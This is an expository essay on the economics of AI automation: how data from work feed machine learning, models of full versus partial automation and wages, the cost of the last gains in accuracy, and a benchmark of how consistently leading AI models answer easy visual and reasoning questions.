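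The model ignores the fact that examples of one kind of claim often help with another, so the machine may learn faster than the table implies. It also ignores new kinds of claim, which appear as criminals invent frauds and people find new ways to let their flats. More data reduces the advantage people have on rare claims, but not the advantage they have on new ones. Suppose 1 claim in 500 is of a kind that first appeared within the past year, and the software needs a year to learn each new kind. However much data it has about old claims, the claims office will still need a person for two claims a week, which is four hours of work.

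### When work produces the data

Most of the examples that machines learn from are by-products of work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a model of the whole economy around this loop. Each time anyone does a task, whether a person or a machine, the economy gains data about it. A machine's productivity at task $i$ is

$$\psi_i = f_i\, D_i^{\eta}$$

where $D_i$ is the stock of data about the task, $f_i$ measures how useful those data are, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much more data help. If $\eta$ is 0.2, ten times more data make the machine 58 percent more productive. Firms use a machine for a task when that is cheaper than using a person. People therefore work on the tasks with the fewest data, and by doing them they add to those data. In the three economists' phrase, labour "trains its own replacement".

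#### Full or partial automation

Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on $\eta$ and on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If data about one task don't help with any other, Farboodi and colleagues prove that:

- Machines end up doing every task if $\sigma \le 1/\eta$.
- People keep some tasks for ever if $\sigma > 1/\eta$ and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are.

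When customers can't easily substitute one task for another, they keep buying the tasks that people do, and data about those tasks accumulate until machines can do them cheaply. When customers can substitute very easily, they switch to the tasks machines already do well, so machines and data concentrate on a few tasks and nobody collects enough data to automate the rest.

With $\eta$ at 0.2, people keep some tasks only if $\sigma$ is above 5. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a $\sigma$ of 0.8 for American industries, so full automation looks like the normal outcome in this model. Full automation becomes certain, for any $\sigma$ and $\eta$, if data about each task help with some others and a chain of such links connects all tasks. Language models seem to have many such links, since practice at writing letters probably helps with writing reports.

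Wages also depend on this condition. If machines end up doing everything, wages rise for a while and then level off, because the gain from better machines exactly offsets the loss from having fewer tasks. If people keep some tasks, wages grow without limit. In the task-based models described earlier, spending shifts towards workers when tasks are poor substitutes. Farboodi and colleagues accept that this helps workers for a time, but argue that in the long run the extra spending produces the data that end the advantage.

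#### A slow end to human tasks

Even when full automation is certain, it takes a long time. If the number of machines is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls roughly as

$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where $t$ is time and $\tau$ is a time scale that depends on how much data already exist and how fast new data arrive. The exponent makes an enormous difference.

| $\eta$ | Time until people do half as many tasks | Time until they do a tenth as many |
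|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $15\tau$ | about $10{,}000\tau$ |
| 0.5 | $\tau$ | $9\tau$ |
| 0.8 | $0.2\tau$ | $0.8\tau$ |

If $\tau$ is one year and $\eta$ is 0.2, people would still do a tenth of their present tasks in 10,000 years. But this long tail can be small, since in the economists' numerical example automation slows markedly only once machines do about 95 percent of tasks. The model assumes that everyone has a job, so a worker who loses one task moves to another, and the model can't show how many people the tail would employ.

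Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because machines are scarce and more useful elsewhere. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, output grows explosively, machines do everything by a finite date, and wages still level off. The infinite growth is a property of the equations, not a forecast, but the result shows that the slow tail, like the comparative-advantage argument, depends on computing power being scarce.

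In the model, data are free to every firm. This fits AI companies better than insurers, which don't publish their unusual claims. Firms can also buy data instead of waiting for them, and AI companies already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Automation may also be uneven. If software work produces data that mainly help automate software work, computing power goes there, and other offices may keep their staff for longer.

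People need fewer examples than machines do to learn a new kind of task, so they would have work for as long as new kinds kept appearing. People would do each new task only until enough data built up for machines to learn it. If new tasks resemble old ones closely enough, machines may do them almost from the start.

### Whether human work has an upper limit

Rare cases aren't necessarily complicated. The policy wording on sublet flats might be one paragraph long, and software that can reason from it may not need any examples. In that case, people are protected by how complicated a task is. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. The limit on what machines can do rises steadily, and the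 outcome depends on which tasks lie beyond it.

Korinek and Suh can't say whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get. A brain can do only a finite amount of computing, which suggests that there is. In a 2023 IMF article, Korinek noted that the idea of no limit fits experience since the Industrial Revolution, because people have kept finding work that machines couldn't do. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

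| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit, and many very complex tasks | Never | Rise for ever |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit | Within 20 years | Collapse as full automation nears |
| Aggressive AGI | Lower upper limit | Within 5 years | Collapse as full automation nears |
| Burst of automation | Machines soon do many tasks, but a long tail is much harder | Not while the tail lasts | Collapse, then recover and grow |

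The last scenario is closest to the hard-case argument. People keep the rare, hard tasks, but wages still collapse at first because so many displaced workers crowd into them. Wages recover only when the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, which could take a long time.

Wages can collapse even if there is no upper limit on the computing power that tasks need. Suppose the share of tasks that need more than $x$ units of computing power is $x^{-\lambda}$, and the limit on what machines can do rises fourfold a year. The computing power used to train leading AI systems was growing at that rate, according to figures Korinek and Suh cite. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, machines automate 13 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If it is 0.5, they automate half. Korinek and Suh prove that wages rise for ever if $\lambda$ is small enough and eventually collapse if it is too large,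 because automation then happens faster than the building of new machines.

They also consider jobs that people choose to reserve for humans, such as those of priests and judges. If enough jobs are reserved this way, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the economic effects of AI, likewise makes automation depend on computing power and leaves out the supply of data. These models suit work in which machines can reason through an unfamiliar case, while Farboodi and colleagues' model suits work in which machines have to see examples first. Claims handling probably involves both kinds of work, since the policy is written down but the signs of a suspicious fire are not.

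### What the last gains in accuracy cost

Some rare cases may not be worth teaching a machine, even if it could learn them. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a system a firm should buy when each improvement costs more than the last. Neil Thompson, who built the model of expertise with Autor, is a coauthor.

They measure work by the uncertainty it removes. If damage to a car has 16 equally likely causes, a person needs four yes-or-no questions to find the right one. If software narrows the list to two, one question remains, so it has saved three-quarters of the person's time. In general, the share of time saved is

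$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}}$$

where $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty at the start, $H_{\text{AI}}$ is what remains after the software has done its part, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is what remains when a typical worker has finished. Full automation therefore requires software as accurate as the worker, not perfect software.

In the tail model with an exponent of 2, a firm might stop automating earlier because software needs data in proportion to $1/u^2$ to leave people a share $u$ of the work. Suppose an insurer pays people $1 million a year for a task, and software that leaves them a share $u$ costs $1,000/u^2$ a year. The software costs $100,000 if it leaves people a tenth of the work and $10 million if it leaves them a hundredth. The total cost of software and labor is lowest when the insurer leaves 12.6 percent of the work to people.

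If a supplier builds one system for 1,000 such insurers, the best choice is to leave only 1.26 percent. The same accuracy costs no more to build, but it saves a thousand times as much in wages. The expense of the last gains in accuracy therefore protects jobs much better when every firm builds its own system than when all of them rent the same one.

#### The estimates for computer vision

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision because the field has plenty of data on how accuracy improves with scale. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes on 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, and had a language model estimate how complicated each task was. They also trained an image model in 80 ways to see how its accuracy changed with its size, data and training.

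With two categories to choose from, a small system saved 80 percent of the human time. A system 20 times larger, with four times the data and five times the training, saved 91 percent. With 500 categories, the small system saved 35 percent and the large one 75 percent.

If every firm had to build its own system, automation would be cost-effective for work that earns 10.8 percent of the wages spent on these visual tasks, and most of that automation would be partial. If one system could serve the whole economy, the cost-effective share would be 99.6 percent, and 95.8 percent would be fully automated. The researchers say partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their computer vision figures support this only when firms don't share systems. They treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound. Sharing within narrow industries, which they consider more realistic, would still make automation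 cost-effective for work that earns 96.7 percent of these wages.

People keep more of the work when it involves many kinds of cases. With sharing within narrow industries, software would take over nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, which takes up about 24 percent of their working time. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on visual tasks, such as telling some 260 species apart, and would keep more than half of that work.

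The estimates assume that wages, output and the list of tasks stay fixed and that software can perfectly replace a person's work. They make no allowance for handing a case over or for the extra time that difficult cases take. They also average over cases. Software that saves three-quarters of the time might settle three claims in four alone, or it might do part of every claim and leave a person to finish it. The model treats these the same, though they would affect the remaining workers very differently. Vision is only a small part of most work, so even if the whole economy shared the software, the automated tasks would account for less than 4 percent of all American pay.

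### How reliable the best models are

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To measure consistency, they asked each model every question six times and calculated from the results how often the model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

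The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent on the test of 16. The lower score means that a firm couldn't rely on the model every time for about one group of questions in seven, not that the models get 14 percent of cases wrong. An insurer that sent such a model 1,000 similar cases would get 20 to 40 wrong answers.

People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8 percent right on one version of each question, even after the researchers dropped questions that too many people missed. Four people tried each question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. On a single try, the best models are therefore more accurate than a typical person, even on questions the researchers wrote to make models fail.

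The results also show how fast known failures disappear. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had failed in mid-2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent correctly. Some models on the panel were small and cheap, so the questions may never have been hard for the best models.

#### Random and repeated mistakes

The model of AI chains assumes that mistakes are random, so a second attempt may succeed. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in consistency to questions a model never got right, and the other half to questions it got right only sometimes.

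Astra makes almost no random mistakes. Over four tries, it would get 2.1 percent of questions wrong every time and give mixed answers on only 0.4 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, would get 16 percent wrong every time and give mixed answers on 31 percent, so trying again would help it a great deal and Astra hardly at all.

Using a second company's model as a check would help less than one might hope, because different models often fail on the same question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed on the same variant of one spatial puzzle but had little trouble with its other three variants.

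It is also hard to tell in advance which questions a model will get wrong. In most of the groups where a leading model made a mistake, it failed on only one of the four variants and got the others right every time. Anthropic's models hedged in only 39 percent of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. The researchers didn't check how often models hedge when they are right, so hedging may not be a useful warning. An insurer that can't tell which answers are wrong has to check them all or accept the mistakes.

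Each exam question needs a single answer, and the models had no tools. Kelly and colleagues left out AI agents, which carry out many steps using other software, so that the results would reflect the models alone. An agent can check its work as it goes, but it also has more chances to fail, so the exam can't show how often an agent would mishandle a whole claim.

#### What people still do better

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects that partly hide one another. More reasoning time helps little with these errors. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones.

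Across 19 types of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

This gives people a real advantage, but one that is unlikely to pay well, because an insurer that needs a person only to count the keys in a photograph doesn't have to hire a claims handler. The exam excludes expert work, so it doesn't test whether models also fail at tasks such as judging a disputed inheritance.
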